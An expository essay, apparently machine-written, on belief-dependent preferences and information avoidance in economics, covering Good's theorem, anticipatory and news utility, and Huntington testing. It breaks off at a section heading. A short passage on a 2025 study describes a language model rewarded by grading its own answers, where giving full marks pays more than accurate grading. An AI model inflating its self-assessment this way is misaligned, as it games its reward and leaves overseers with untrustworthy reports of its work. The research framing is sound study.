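# Belief-dependent preferences in economics and AI systems rewarded for judging themselves successful

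## Preferences about outcomes and preferences about beliefs

A person has a belief-dependent preference when what they believe affects how well off they are, apart from what actually happens. Standard economic theory leaves such preferences out and treats beliefs as useful only for making good choices. A growing number of economists now include them, partly to explain why people turn down free and useful information. A similar structure has appeared in artificial intelligence, where developers sometimes train a system using its own judgement of its work.

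James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on the condition that the report leave out apolipoprotein E, because of its association with Alzheimer's disease, which in its late-onset form is heritable and has no cure. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, a meta-analysis of research on patients who refuse such knowledge, opens with this case. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) count a refusal as information avoidance only if the person knows that the information is available and would decline it even if it were free. Someone who skips an expensive scan may only want to save money, but the extra result would have cost Watson nothing because the sequencing was going ahead anyway.

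The AI case comes from *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025). A language model writes an answer and then grades it from 0 to 1. That grade is the model's reward in training, regardless of how good the answer is.

Watson's assessment of his chances of dementia and the model's assessment of the quality of its answers both matter in themselves, beyond their use in getting things right. Both cases raise the question of when such an agent benefits from avoiding evidence or from holding an assessment that the evidence does not support. This is a puzzle because there is a theory under which it should never happen.

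### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

Economists use utility to measure how well off an outcome leaves someone. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard assumption is that people maximise expected utility, which means they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. The probabilities come from their beliefs. Molnar and Loewenstein point out in *Thoughts and Players* that beliefs in this sense, unlike tastes, can be checked against a benchmark. For example, someone who gives a 90% chance to things that happen half the time is wrong.

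A patient thinks there is a 40% probability that she has a treatable condition. Relative to doing nothing, which scores 0, treatment would leave her 1 unit better off if she has the condition and, because of side effects, 1 unit worse off if she does not. The expected utility of treatment is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, so she does nothing. She would accept treatment only if she put the probability above 50%.

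Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change her belief. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence equals the probability of the hypothesis and the evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence. Suppose a test comes out positive for 75% of people who have the condition and for 25% of people who do not. Of 100 patients like her, 40 have the condition, and 30 of those test positive. Of the 60 who do not have it, 15 test positive. So 30 of the 45 positive results are correct, and a positive result should raise her belief from 40% to about 67%. Of the 55 patients who test negative, 10 have the condition, so a negative result should lower her belief to about 18%. A Bayesian reasoner is someone who revises beliefs in this way, taking account of how the evidence came about.

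### Why free information should never hurt

Suppose this test is free. Without it, the patient does nothing and scores 0. With it, she can accept treatment after a positive result and refuse it after a negative one. If 100 such patients all do this, treatment helps 30 and harms 15, a net gain of 15 units, or 0.15 per patient. This gain from better decisions is the instrumental value of the information.

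The test can still mislead, and because of it fifteen healthy people go through a useless treatment and ten sick people go without. But the claim is about what the patient should expect before taking the test, given their own probabilities, and by that standard the test is worth having.

A weaker test might be worth nothing. If it came out positive for 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, a positive result would raise her belief only to about 45%, still too low for treatment to make sense. She would do nothing whatever the result and score 0, as before. The information does her no harm, because she can ignore it.

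The general argument has the same shape. Write P(e) for the probability of each possible result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of action a given that result. Then

sum over e of P(e) × [max over a of EU(a | e)] ≥ max over a of [sum over e of P(e) × EU(a | e)].

On the left, the person looks first and picks the best action for each result. On the right, she chooses without looking, so she commits to one action for all results. No action can beat the best action for a given result, so the total on the left is at least as large as the total on the right. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the two sides to a government that may either set one tax regime for the whole United States or give each state the regime that raises its income most. The state-by-state scheme cannot do worse, because the government can still use the national regime in every state. It does strictly better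 if at least one state gains from a different regime, just as a test has positive value if at least one of its possible results would change the decision for the better.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, published this proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved a related theorem that compares experiments. If one experiment's results are equivalent to another's with random noise added, then every expected-utility maximiser does at least as well with the less noisy experiment, whatever the decision.

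Watson's choice is hard to reconcile with the theorem, even if no treatment or other decision of his depended on the result. In that case, the standard theory predicts that he would be indifferent, since he could have received the page and thrown it away. It gives him no reason to insist that the page stay blank. The theory also predicts that a patient with a treatable condition should want the test, rather than merely be indifferent to it.

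### What the proof takes for granted

The result depends on several assumptions, the most important here being that utility comes only from outcomes. The patient's calculation assigns utilities to being ill or well and treated or untreated, but none to the worry that comes with a belief of 67%.

The proof also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the person knows. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who avoids asking members whether they would accept management's first offer, because not knowing the answer lets the leader bargain harder. This choice is ordinary strategy and doesn't depend on any feelings about beliefs. The same reasoning can apply to one person whose priorities change over time. A nonsmoker who overestimates the dangers of smoking might avoid accurate figures for fear of being tempted to smoke.

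The theorem also assumes that learning something does not itself affect the outcome. An observation may change the person's beliefs about the relevant facts, but not the facts themselves. The theorem therefore does not cover a speaker who watches a recording of an earlier, bad performance, loses confidence and speaks worse that evening. Watching the recording has changed how well the speaker performs, and deciding to ignore it would not undo that.

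Ahmed and Salow argue that there is also a less obvious assumption, that people can tell exactly what evidence they have received. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position only to the true one and its two neighbours. The viewer can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, the glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so "even" seems about 67% likely, and the viewer buys the losing bet. The same thing happens at every position, so anyone who foresees this should refuse to look.

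The viewer could reason backwards from the evidence to the hand's true position only by knowing exactly which three positions the glance left open, and on Ahmed and Salow's account a blurred glance does not reveal this. Philosophers dispute that account, but Ahmed and Salow need only the modest point that a supposed platitude should not depend on a contested theory of perception. The theorem still holds for most practical purposes despite the clock example, but people who care about their beliefs are a more serious problem for it.

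### Four kinds of belief-dependent preference

Economists did not always leave such people out. Jeremy Bentham, who introduced the concept of utility, listed the pleasures of expectation, memory and a good reputation among its sources. According to Molnar and Loewenstein, the view that beliefs are merely inputs to decisions became dominant only around the middle of the twentieth century. When George Stigler founded the economics of information, he assumed that information is valuable only to the extent that it improves decisions. He made this simplification to keep the problem tractable, and nobody had shown that it was true of people.

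Dropping this assumption lets utility depend on both what happens and what someone believes. The proof then fails at the step where the person ignores the information, because someone who doesn't act on a test result has still learned it. Suppose a positive result causes a patient dread that lowers her utility by 0.4 units, and a negative result brings no matching relief. If 45 in 100 results are positive, dread lowers her utility by 0.18 on average, more than the 0.15 she gains through better treatment. She should therefore refuse the test, even though it is free and useful. This conclusion depends on the asymmetry between dread and relief. If relief after a negative result made up for the dread after a positive one, the test would be worth taking.

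Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, collect formulas for many such feelings. Four kinds are worth keeping apart.

Sometimes the level of a belief matters. The standard example is anxiety, a form of anticipatory utility, which is pleasure or distress felt now because of what one expects later. In a model by the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, an investor's present wellbeing rises with the payoff she expects and falls with its variance, a measure of how widely the possible payoffs spread. A share that will pay 0 or 100 with equal chances has the same expected payoff as a bond that pays 50 for certain, but the share makes her more anxious. She may therefore accept a lower return on the bond even if she is otherwise indifferent to risk.

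In other cases a change in belief does the work, as in disappointment. The simplest formula is

utility = payoff − θ × (expected payoff − payoff),

where the second term applies only when the payoff falls short of the expectation, and θ measures how much the person minds. Let two people win nothing, one who expected nothing and one who held an even chance of 100. With θ at 0.5, the first has a utility of 0 and the second −25, although the same thing happened to both. Dufwenberg's own illustration is that he has just failed to win a million dollars and does not mind in the least, whereas he certainly would if he had been about to win it at poker and his opponent had drawn the one card that beat him. Illness can work in the same way. In a model by Botond Kőszegi, which Golman and colleagues describe, a patient who receives a bad diagnosis may gain from treatment but loses from no longer thinking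 of himself as healthy.

A third possibility is that people care about what they believe about themselves, such as that they are clever or competent. The formula adds to the payoff a term that rises with the person's estimate of their own ability. If a fall in that estimate hurts more than an equal rise pleases, it can make sense to accept a worse expected result in exchange for weaker evidence about one's ability. For example, a student might stay up all night before an exam, so that a poor mark will reveal little about how able she is.

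Finally, a person's preferences can depend on what someone else believes. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a traveller who feels guilty if she tips a taxi driver less than he expects. Her utility is the money she keeps, minus θ times any amount by which the tip falls short of his expectation. If θ is 2, each dollar she holds back from what he expects saves her one dollar but adds guilt equivalent to losing two. So she tips exactly what she thinks he expects, and would tip differently if she thought he expected a different amount. Concern for reputation is also a preference about other people's beliefs.

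The kinds can overlap because level and change describe how a belief enters utility, while the other distinctions concern what the belief is about and who holds it. Shame at a bad mark may involve a change in what a student believes about themselves and, if the class has seen the mark, in what other people believe too. This overlap makes behaviour hard to interpret. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, criticises existing theories for not specifying which observable choices would separate a person's tastes about outcomes from that person's beliefs. Refusing a test is therefore good evidence that something in the standard account has failed, but much weaker evidence about which feeling caused the refusal.

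### Policy, reward and self-assessment

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and produces a response. Its policy is the rule, learned in training, that it uses to choose its outputs. In practice, the policy is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together give each possible response a probability. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many responses, some procedure gives each one a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. For example, if correct answers to a sum earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, a model that starts by answering correctly three times in ten will tend to do so more often over many rounds. The reward is part of the training procedure and need not be anything the system wants.

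A self-assessment is a system's own estimate of how well it has done. The system may state this estimate as a grade or imply it through its confidence, such as the probability it gives to its own answer. Researchers may also read the estimate from the system's internal activity. The phrase "feeling successful" refers to this estimate, without assuming that the system experiences anything. A self-assessment reward depends wholly or partly on such an estimate.

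A model that grades its own answers is the clearest case. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* distinguishes the intended reward, the true quality of the answer, from the implemented reward, the grade the model chose. If an answer's true quality is 0.3, the model receives a reward of 0.3 for grading it accurately and 1 for giving it full marks.

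## Anticipatory utility and the demand for information

The patient refused a useful test because a bad result would cause dread and a good one would bring no matching relief. That asymmetry was an assumption. Economists who study anticipatory utility try to derive such asymmetries from how people value their expectations. They started by asking why people sometimes put off a pleasure or hurry towards a pain, which is a simpler puzzle because it involves no uncertainty.

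### Savouring and dread

Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to get a kiss from a film star of their choice, and the most they would pay to avoid a non-lethal electric shock. They gave a price for each event happening immediately and after delays of up to ten years, assuming it was certain to happen. On average, they valued a kiss in three days at about 1.8 times a kiss now, and would pay about 1.8 times as much to avoid a shock in ten years as to avoid an immediate one. Standard theory assumes that people discount the future, so it predicts that both amounts should fall with delay. The students' valuations of gaining and losing money did fall in this way.

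These averages are rough because they come from only thirty hypothetical answers, and the standard error on the three-day kiss was about 0.5. But Loewenstein found something similar with an unpleasant job. He asked 37 people what they would charge, if paid up front, to clean 100 hamster cages. The average was $30 to do it in the coming week and $37 to do it a year later, and only two people asked for less money to do it later.

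His explanation is that waiting has a utility of its own. Savouring is the pleasure of looking forward to something, and dread is the distress of expecting something bad. Take an event that starts at time T, lasts for a period L and gives a steady utility U while it lasts. At an earlier time t, the person already feels

anticipation = (α/δ) × U × (1 − e^(−δL)) × e^(−δ(T − t)).

α measures how vividly the person can imagine the event, and δ measures how quickly anticipation fades with distance in time. Someone with a low δ savours or dreads even events far in the future. The event's value today is the sum of the anticipation over the whole wait and the utility of the event itself, all discounted at an ordinary rate r.

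A slightly longer wait gives more savouring but postpones the pleasure itself. Some delay is worthwhile if

(α/δ) × (1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL).

For a very brief event this reduces to α > r, and for a permanent one to α > δ, which is harder to satisfy because Loewenstein assumes that δ is larger than r. So people should postpone vivid, brief pleasures, like the kiss, and want to get vivid, brief pains over with, but they should not want to hurry a permanent loss, such as the loss of a leg. *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, which covers three main and twelve supplementary studies, supports the idea that anticipation works against ordinary impatience. It also finds that the effect differs between good and bad events, with people wanting good things immediately more than they want to delay bad ones.

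Savouring depends on belief. Loewenstein points out that someone who keeps postponing a treat may stop believing they will ever have it, and then they can no longer savour it. But information plays no role in his model, because the person already knows what will happen and when.

### Anticipation under uncertainty

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility to people who have feelings about an outcome they do not yet know. Their model has two periods. In the first, the person waits, holding some belief about what is coming, and in the second the outcome arrives. A simplified version of what the person maximises is

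expected value of [a(p) + u(x)],

where x is the outcome, u is ordinary utility, p is the belief held during the wait, and a(p) is how good or bad it feels to wait with that belief. If a(p) is always zero, this is the standard theory. The anxious investor who dislikes variance is a special case, in which a(p) falls as the possible payoffs spread out.

Caplin and Leahy show that anticipation can also make people's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose the investor buys a bond because a share, which pays more on average, would mean a year of worry. If she were offered the same choice a minute before the payout, she would take the share, because she would have almost no time left to worry. An adviser who wanted to follow her preferences would have to decide which choice to respect.

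The belief p is the one she holds after any information has arrived, so choosing whether to take a test means choosing which beliefs she might hold while she waits.

### The average-belief rule and the curvature condition

A Bayesian reasoner who enjoys optimistic beliefs cannot expect to become more optimistic by looking for good news. The test in the first section would move the patient's belief from 40% to about 67% if the result is positive, or to about 18% if it is negative. The chances of these results are 45% and 55%, so her average belief after the test would be 0.45 × 0.667 + 0.55 × 0.182 = 0.40, the same as before.

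Under the average-belief rule, a Bayesian reasoner's expected future belief equals their present belief, so their beliefs form a martingale. This follows because the chance of a result, multiplied by the probability of the hypothesis given that result, is the probability of both together, and adding this up over all possible results gives the original probability of the hypothesis. The rule holds even for a biased test, as long as the person knows about the bias and allows for it.

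A test therefore replaces one belief with a spread of possible beliefs around the same average. Whether the person likes the spread depends on the shape of a(p). If a(p) is a straight line, the average feeling after the test equals the feeling without it, so the person is indifferent to information that has no other use. If a(p) is concave (bends down), the average feeling after the test is lower, and the person avoids such information. If a(p) is convex (bends up), the average is higher, and the person wants the information for its own sake.

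Let p now be the chance that a patient is healthy, and suppose her anticipatory utility is √p. If p is 0.5 and she isn't tested, her anticipatory utility is √0.5, or about 0.707. A conclusive test would change it to either 1 or 0, each with probability 0.5, so its expected value would be 0.5. Taking the test therefore lowers her expected anticipatory utility by about 0.207.

Now suppose the test allows treatment if she is ill, and that treatment would improve her later health but the prospect of it does not comfort her during the wait. She has a one-half chance of needing treatment, so she takes the test only if treatment is worth more than 0.207/0.5, or about 0.41, when she is ill. If it is worth 0.3, she refuses a free test that would improve her expected health. Her choice depends on the shape of the curve.

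| Anticipation from a chance p of being healthy | Without the test | Expected with the test | Worth of treatment when ill at which she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p (bends down) | 0.707 | 0.5 | More than about 0.41 |
| p (straight line) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Anything above 0 |
| p² (bends up) | 0.25 | 0.5 | Any, including 0 |

The patient with the square utility would give up as much as 0.25 units of utility to take the test even if there were no treatment. All three patients would rather believe that they are healthy, so a wish for good news cannot explain why only one of them might refuse. They differ in which changes in belief matter most to them. For the patient with the square root utility, moving from no chance of health to a 10% chance adds 0.32, while moving from 90% to certainty adds only 0.05. She values having some hope, and a full test might take it away. For the patient with the square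 utility, the move from 90% to certainty adds 0.19 and the move from zero to 10% only 0.01, so the remaining doubt bothers her more.

The instrumental value of information also depends on how a curve bends. The first section's patient scored 0 for doing nothing and, if q is her chance of having the condition, 2q − 1 for treatment. If she chooses the better option, her score stays at 0 until q reaches 50% and then rises, so its curve bends up. Any curve made by taking the highest of several straight lines bends up or stays straight, which is another way to state Good's theorem. *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) shows that anticipatory feelings and the value of later decisions can be combined into one function of belief. Someone avoids useful information when the feelings bend this combined curve down more than better decisions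 bend it up. The argument doesn't depend on being human, so the same condition would apply to a machine whose reward depended on its own beliefs, provided that it updated by Bayes' rule.

### Caring about timing without any stated feeling

Before economists modelled anxiety in this way, *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) presented a theory of people who care when uncertainty resolves. The theory starts from choices between lotteries that may offer the same prizes at the same odds but reveal the result at different times. It gives conditions under which a particular kind of utility function describes those choices.

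*The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A person picks one of three boxes, exactly one of which contains $10, and can find out now or in two minutes whether it was the right one. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, finding out now has an expected value of 1/3. Finding out later is worth f(1/3), where f converts a chance of winning that is still open into present value. The person prefers to find out now if f is convex, which makes f(1/3) less than 1/3, and prefers to wait if f is concave.

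This is the same curvature condition, but Kreps and Porteus attach no feeling to it. Their formula would fit someone who waits out of dread as well as someone whose reason for waiting is unknown. Their theory also concerns when uncertainty is resolved, and there was no uncertainty in Loewenstein's survey, where the kiss was certain and only its date varied. Caplin and Leahy use the curve to represent anxiety, so evidence about anxiety can count for or against their explanation. Choices about timing would not be enough to show whether they are right, and Eliaz and Spiegler accept that preferences about beliefs can sometimes be redescribed as preferences about timing.

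### Patients and doctors

In 2003 Botond Kőszegi used Caplin and Leahy's framework to study how patients seek medical information. For someone like the square-root patient, the decision to get tested depends on the value of treatment as well as on fear. A medical advance that raised the value of treatment from 0.3 to 0.5 would lead her to take the test, even if the diagnosis frightened her just as much.

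She might also prefer a less accurate test. Suppose a test is positive for 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones, and the doctor treats only those who test positive. Treatment does not harm healthy patients. The result moves her chance of being healthy to 0.75 or 0.25, instead of the 1 or 0 of a perfect test, so her expected anticipation falls only from 0.707 to 0.683. If treatment is worth 0.3, she gains about 0.11 in expected health and loses about 0.02 in anticipation, so she takes the test. With the perfect test, she would gain 0.15 in expected health but lose 0.207 in anticipation. Blackwell's theorem, under which nobody does worse with the more accurate of two such tests, therefore does not apply to her.

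The framework also raises the question of what a kind doctor should tell a patient. In a later paper, Caplin and Leahy considered a doctor who knows whether a patient's health is good or bad and wants to maximise the patient's utility, including their feelings. Some patients prefer their beliefs to stay close to what they already are, while others want them to change. The patient announces which type they are, and the doctor then decides whether to reveal the truth.

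A doctor cannot protect the first type by passing on only good news. If healthy patients always hear that they are healthy, a Bayesian patient who hears nothing will conclude that they are ill, and expected anticipation drops to 0.5, as if the doctor had told everyone. To keep it at 0.707, the doctor has to stay silent with healthy patients too. Kőszegi extended the problem to doctors whose statements patients cannot verify and to patients who can visit more than one doctor. Andrew Caplin's research page, *Anticipatory Utility*, describes a model in which people fear AIDS testing, along with a scheme designed to encourage testing and slow the spread of the disease.

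### Utility from changes in belief

So far, the feeling has depended on the belief a person holds while waiting. It could instead come from the moment when the belief changes. Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin introduced a model of this kind in 2009, which economists call news utility. Duraj and He (2019), in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, use a simple form of it:

news utility in a period = μ(new expected outcome utility − old expected outcome utility).

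The function μ measures the pleasure from good news and the disappointment from bad news. The person's total utility is the sum of μ over all periods plus the utility of the final outcome.

In the most common version, people are loss averse, meaning that bad news hurts more than equally large good news pleases. Suppose bad news counts double, being healthy is worth 1 and being ill is worth 0. A patient with an even chance of being ill can take a test that will tell her for certain. Good news would be worth 0.5 and bad news −1, so the test's expected news utility is −0.25. If she would otherwise never find out, she should refuse the test unless it has some other use.

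If she is going to find out anyway, her expected news utility depends on how the news arrives. Suppose she first takes the less accurate test, which moves her belief to 0.75 or 0.25, and learns the truth later. The first step has an expected news utility of −0.125 and the second −0.1875, a total of −0.3125. Some of the gains and losses in her belief cancel out, but she feels each loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. This is why Kőszegi and Rabin predict that such people prefer to learn everything at once.

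Duraj and He keep this model but assume diminishing sensitivity, so that doubling the size of a piece of news less than doubles its effect. If μ is the square root for good news, a single rise of 0.2 is worth 0.45, but two rises of 0.1 are worth 0.63 together. People then want to receive good news in small pieces and bad news all at once.

Their example is a televised debate that candidate A loses as soon as she makes a mistake. Each minute without a mistake is a little good news for her supporters, so they should want to watch live, as long as they are not too loss averse. The same minute is a little bad news for her opponent's supporters, so they should prefer to read the result the next morning. Both groups face the same probabilities and differ only in which result they want.

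### The objection from choices of information source

Eliaz and Spiegler argue that models in which utility depends on the belief a person ends up with often cannot explain the behaviour that inspired them, if people follow Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility.

Choices of information reveal very little about which beliefs a person likes. Suppose a second patient's anticipation is √p − 2p. Certainty of health is worth −1 to him and certainty of illness 0, so he would rather be certain of illness than of health, the opposite of the square-root patient's preference. At an even chance, his anticipation is −0.293 without the full test and −0.5 on average with it. The test therefore lowers his average anticipation by 0.207, the same amount as hers. The two will also agree about every other test because, by the average-belief rule, subtracting 2p takes away the same average amount whichever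 test they choose. By the same argument, a left-wing reader and a right-wing reader who each want to see their own side proved right could have identical preferences over newspapers.

The models also fail to produce some familiar patterns. Eliaz and Spiegler describe a patient who wants the most accurate test when he is fairly sure he is healthy, but avoids accurate tests when he is fairly sure he is ill. No function of belief can produce this pattern. The proof begins by adding a straight line to the function so that certainty of health and certainty of illness are both worth 0. This changes none of his choices and makes a perfect test always worth 0.

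Suppose he starts out 96% sure that he is healthy. Of 1,000 people like him, 960 are healthy and 40 are ill. An imperfect test flags all 40 ill people and 10 of the healthy ones. Anyone flagged then has a 20% chance of being healthy, and everyone else is certainly healthy. Because certainty is worth 0, the perfect test is worth 0, and the imperfect test is worth 0.05 times the value of believing "20%". If he prefers the perfect test, the value of believing "20%" cannot be above 0. A patient who starts at 20% therefore has no reason to avoid the perfect test, since it is at least as good as remaining at 20%. The same argument works for any pessimistic starting point.

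The proof requires that the confident patient prefer the perfect test to every imperfect one. Someone whose curve bends up in some places and down in others can choose a perfect test over no test when optimistic and refuse it when pessimistic. But the optimist must then like some imperfect test even more, which contradicts Eliaz and Spiegler's description of the patient.

Eliaz and Spiegler's other example is a student choosing a thesis adviser. A lenient adviser praises every good thesis and some bad ones, a tough adviser criticises every bad thesis and some good ones, and an objective adviser is always right. They prove that no function of belief ranks the advisers lenient, objective, tough across the range of starting beliefs they consider, although that ranking seems natural for a student who wants to believe in the thesis. A Bayesian student discounts praise from a lenient adviser. If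 the thesis has a 60% chance of being good and the lenient adviser praises one bad thesis in five, the chance of praise is 68%, compared with 60% from the objective adviser, but the praise makes the student only 88% sure that the thesis is good.

These results do not affect Kőszegi's paper or Caplin and Leahy's paper on doctors, because each considers behaviour from one fixed starting belief. The objection applies when someone uses a single curve to explain how behaviour changes as people become more hopeful or more worried. Gul and colleagues' experiment with three boxes shows a similar limit for the Kreps–Porteus formula. With one prize, most of their 125 students chose to have their own box opened last, so that their chance of winning either rose to one half or fell to zero along the way. With two prizes, where that order could make winning certain early or lower their chance to one half,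 they were more inclined to choose immediate disclosure. Under the formula, both choices depend only on whether f(1/2) is above or below 1/2, so a person should decide the same way each time.

### Ways out of the objection

Eliaz and Spiegler leave open the possibility that people have feelings about their beliefs. They consider replacing expected utility with another rule, but doubt there would be a convincing reason to pick any particular alternative. Another option is to let utility depend on the old belief as well as the new one, as news utility does.

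Loss aversion alone does not make the patient's choice depend on his starting belief. If the alternative is never finding out, the simple version makes him refuse a useless test whatever he believes. Diminishing sensitivity can make the choice depend on his belief. Suppose that μ is the square root of the change in belief, with a minus sign for bad news, and that losses get no extra weight. For someone 80% sure of being healthy, a perfect test is worth 0.8 × √0.2 − 0.2 × √0.8, or about 0.18, so he takes it. For someone 20% sure, it is worth about −0.18, so he refuses.

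Eliaz and Spiegler also object to this approach because a person's old belief was itself formed by updating an earlier one, which makes it unclear where the account should start. They add that people don't choose their starting beliefs, so their choices of test cannot show whether they would rather reach a given belief from one starting point or from another.

They prefer to drop the assumption that people follow Bayes' rule. A student who takes a lenient adviser's praise at face value gets more good news, so the model again produces the natural ranking of advisers. The explanation then lies in how people form beliefs, which no longer have to satisfy the average-belief rule.

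Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues keep both Bayes' rule and expected utility in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*. They argue that news draws attention to a belief as well as updating it, and that a belief affects people more when they are thinking about it. Someone who suspects bad news can think about other things for most of the day, but this is much harder just after hearing the news.

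A simple version multiplies the value of a belief by the attention it gets. Suppose a patient who thinks she is healthy with probability p values that belief at p − 0.5, so that an even chance feels neutral, and any test result doubles her attention from 1 to 2. If she is 80% sure of being healthy, her utility without the test is 0.3. The test leaves the average value of her belief at 0.3 but doubles her attention to it, which raises her expected utility to 0.6, so she takes the test. If she is only 20% sure, the test lowers her expected utility from −0.3 to −0.6, so she refuses. Value is linear in p, so her choice depends on whether her belief is pleasant or unpleasant to think about, not on curvature. Eliaz and Spiegler's adjustment, which adds a linear term to the value of a belief, can now change choices because the extra attention multiplies that term too.

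The result depends on what controls attention. In the model of Golman and colleagues, attention rises with the importance of a question, with how strongly the situation brings it to mind, and with surprise, which they measure by how far beliefs move. Surprise can work against the example, because bad news would be much more surprising than good news for the patient who is 80% sure of being healthy. If extra attention came only from surprise and was proportional to it, she would refuse the test and the pessimist would take it. The reply therefore works only if expected news also holds people's attention. It is stronger when every possible answer is unpleasant to think about, since any extra attention then makes things worse.

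The theory also includes curiosity, which can lead people to seek information they would otherwise avoid. An employee may not want to think about a poor appraisal but still open hers because she cannot stop wondering what it contains. Anticipation alone gives people no reason to want the answer to a riddle if they don't mind what the answer turns out to be, but Golman and colleagues expect them to want it once they are thinking about the question.

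They tested these ideas in five online experiments with 2,361 participants, using information that could not improve any decision. In four of them, people wanted the answer to a riddle, or their own score on a test, more when the question seemed more important and when it had come up more recently. These four experiments changed attention indirectly and mainly support the account of curiosity. In the fifth, which bears more directly on Eliaz and Spiegler's objection, people were more willing to see feedback on their own performance when they expected it to be good.

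## Evidence that people avoid information

The information in Golman and colleagues' experiments could not improve any decision, so people lost nothing practical by refusing it. Useful information, such as a diagnosis that would change how someone plans the next twenty years, is a harder test of Good's theorem. Many people go without such information, but often for ordinary reasons that a researcher has to rule out before concluding that they would rather not know.

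### Ordinary reasons for not knowing

In their earlier review, Golman and colleagues don't count people as avoiding information if they don't know it exists or are put off only by its cost. People can know that information exists without knowing its content, as when a lecturer knows that the student ratings have arrived but not whether they are good or bad.

Cost is harder to rule out, because almost all information takes time or money to get, and a medical result can also affect a person's insurance. People may use the cost of a test as an excuse, to themselves or to others, when they would have refused it anyway. The most convincing evidence therefore comes from people who give up money to stay ignorant.

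People also ignore information because their attention is limited and the information isn't worth the effort of thinking about it. Economists call this rational inattention. Golman and colleagues don't count it as avoidance, because thinking about the information takes effort. They do count it as avoidance when someone could easily spare the attention but looks away because the news might be unpleasant.

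These distinctions make a large difference to estimates of how many people avoid information. Golman and colleagues describe a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never went back for the result, but only 23% of that group, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they had stayed away out of fear. Some of the others may have been afraid without admitting it, but counting all of them as avoiders would make the estimate more than four times as high.

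### People at risk of Huntington disease

Huntington disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about twenty years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and everyone who carries it eventually becomes ill. A blood test for the gene has been available since 1993. There is no cure, but a result can help people decide when to retire or whether to have children.

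*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data from a study that followed 1,001 people at risk of Huntington disease in the United States and Canada for about ten years. None had taken the genetic test before joining. About 7% took it during the study, and only about 5% took it before they had any signs of the disease. Testing rates are similar among at-risk people in general, which suggests that the low rates aren't just a result of recruiting only untested people.

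The laboratory charges $200 to $300 for the test, and consultations can double the bill. When participants were asked why they had not taken it, only 20% called its financial cost an important reason and 8% the time it takes, while 60% said they preferred living with uncertainty. Canadians, who have less reason to worry about losing insurance, took the test only slightly more often than Americans (7% against 5%). People can misreport their reasons, and the two countries differ in other ways. But in a separate dataset, 75% of untested people who noticed symptoms went on to take the same test to confirm the disease. A confirmed diagnosis has other uses, such as supporting a disability claim, but the price evidently did not stop these people from taking the test.

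Oster and colleagues also found that people certain they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people certain they did not. The two groups differed in divorce, pregnancy, finances and recreation as well. People who were uncertain behaved almost exactly like non-carriers. Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose comforting beliefs and then act on them.

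For many participants, though, such behaviour needs no special explanation, and it is surprising only in people with clear signs of the disease. If retiring too late when ill is exactly as bad as retiring too early when healthy, anyone whose risk is below 50% should plan as a non-carrier would. That includes people who reach middle age without symptoms.

Among untested people whose examiner was at least 99% sure they had the disease, the average estimate of their own risk was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance at all. Oster and colleagues originally reported that people were too optimistic at every level of symptoms, but this was partly because of an error in calculating the actual risk. In the corrected figures, people with few symptoms judge their risk accurately, and only those with more advanced symptoms are too optimistic.

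The disease itself may cause some of that remaining optimism. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that it damages brain regions involved in recognising one's own impairments. Patients overrate their own abilities but can judge other people's accurately. In a study of people who already knew they carried the gene, half of those who developed visible symptoms did not notice them at first. Because they knew their test results, they were not protecting a hope that they lacked the gene. The correction, which came after Klinowski and Paulsen's paper, strengthens their argument because it confines the optimism to the people most likely to have this kind of damage.

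Dread could explain why people with no symptoms and an accurate idea of their risk refuse the test, which neither brain damage nor a distorted belief explains. The square-root patient in the previous section had an even chance of being healthy and refused a test that would have brought her a benefit of 0.3 if she was ill. Suppose that being able to plan is worth the same 0.3 if she is ill. If her chance of being healthy falls to 10%, she accepts the test, because the expected gain from planning is 0.27 and the loss in anticipation is 0.216. Consistent with this, Oster and colleagues found that people were more likely to take the test as signs of the disease appeared. They had rejected a model of this kind partly because it cannot produce overoptimistic beliefs, but that objection is weaker now that most of the optimism has gone.

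Some people find the uncertainty worse than the test. In *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, nine interviewees described worrying that ordinary slips, such as dropping their keys, were symptoms. One had been almost certain of carrying the gene, and someone that certain has little comfort to lose by finding out.

### Giving up ten dollars to avoid a herpes test

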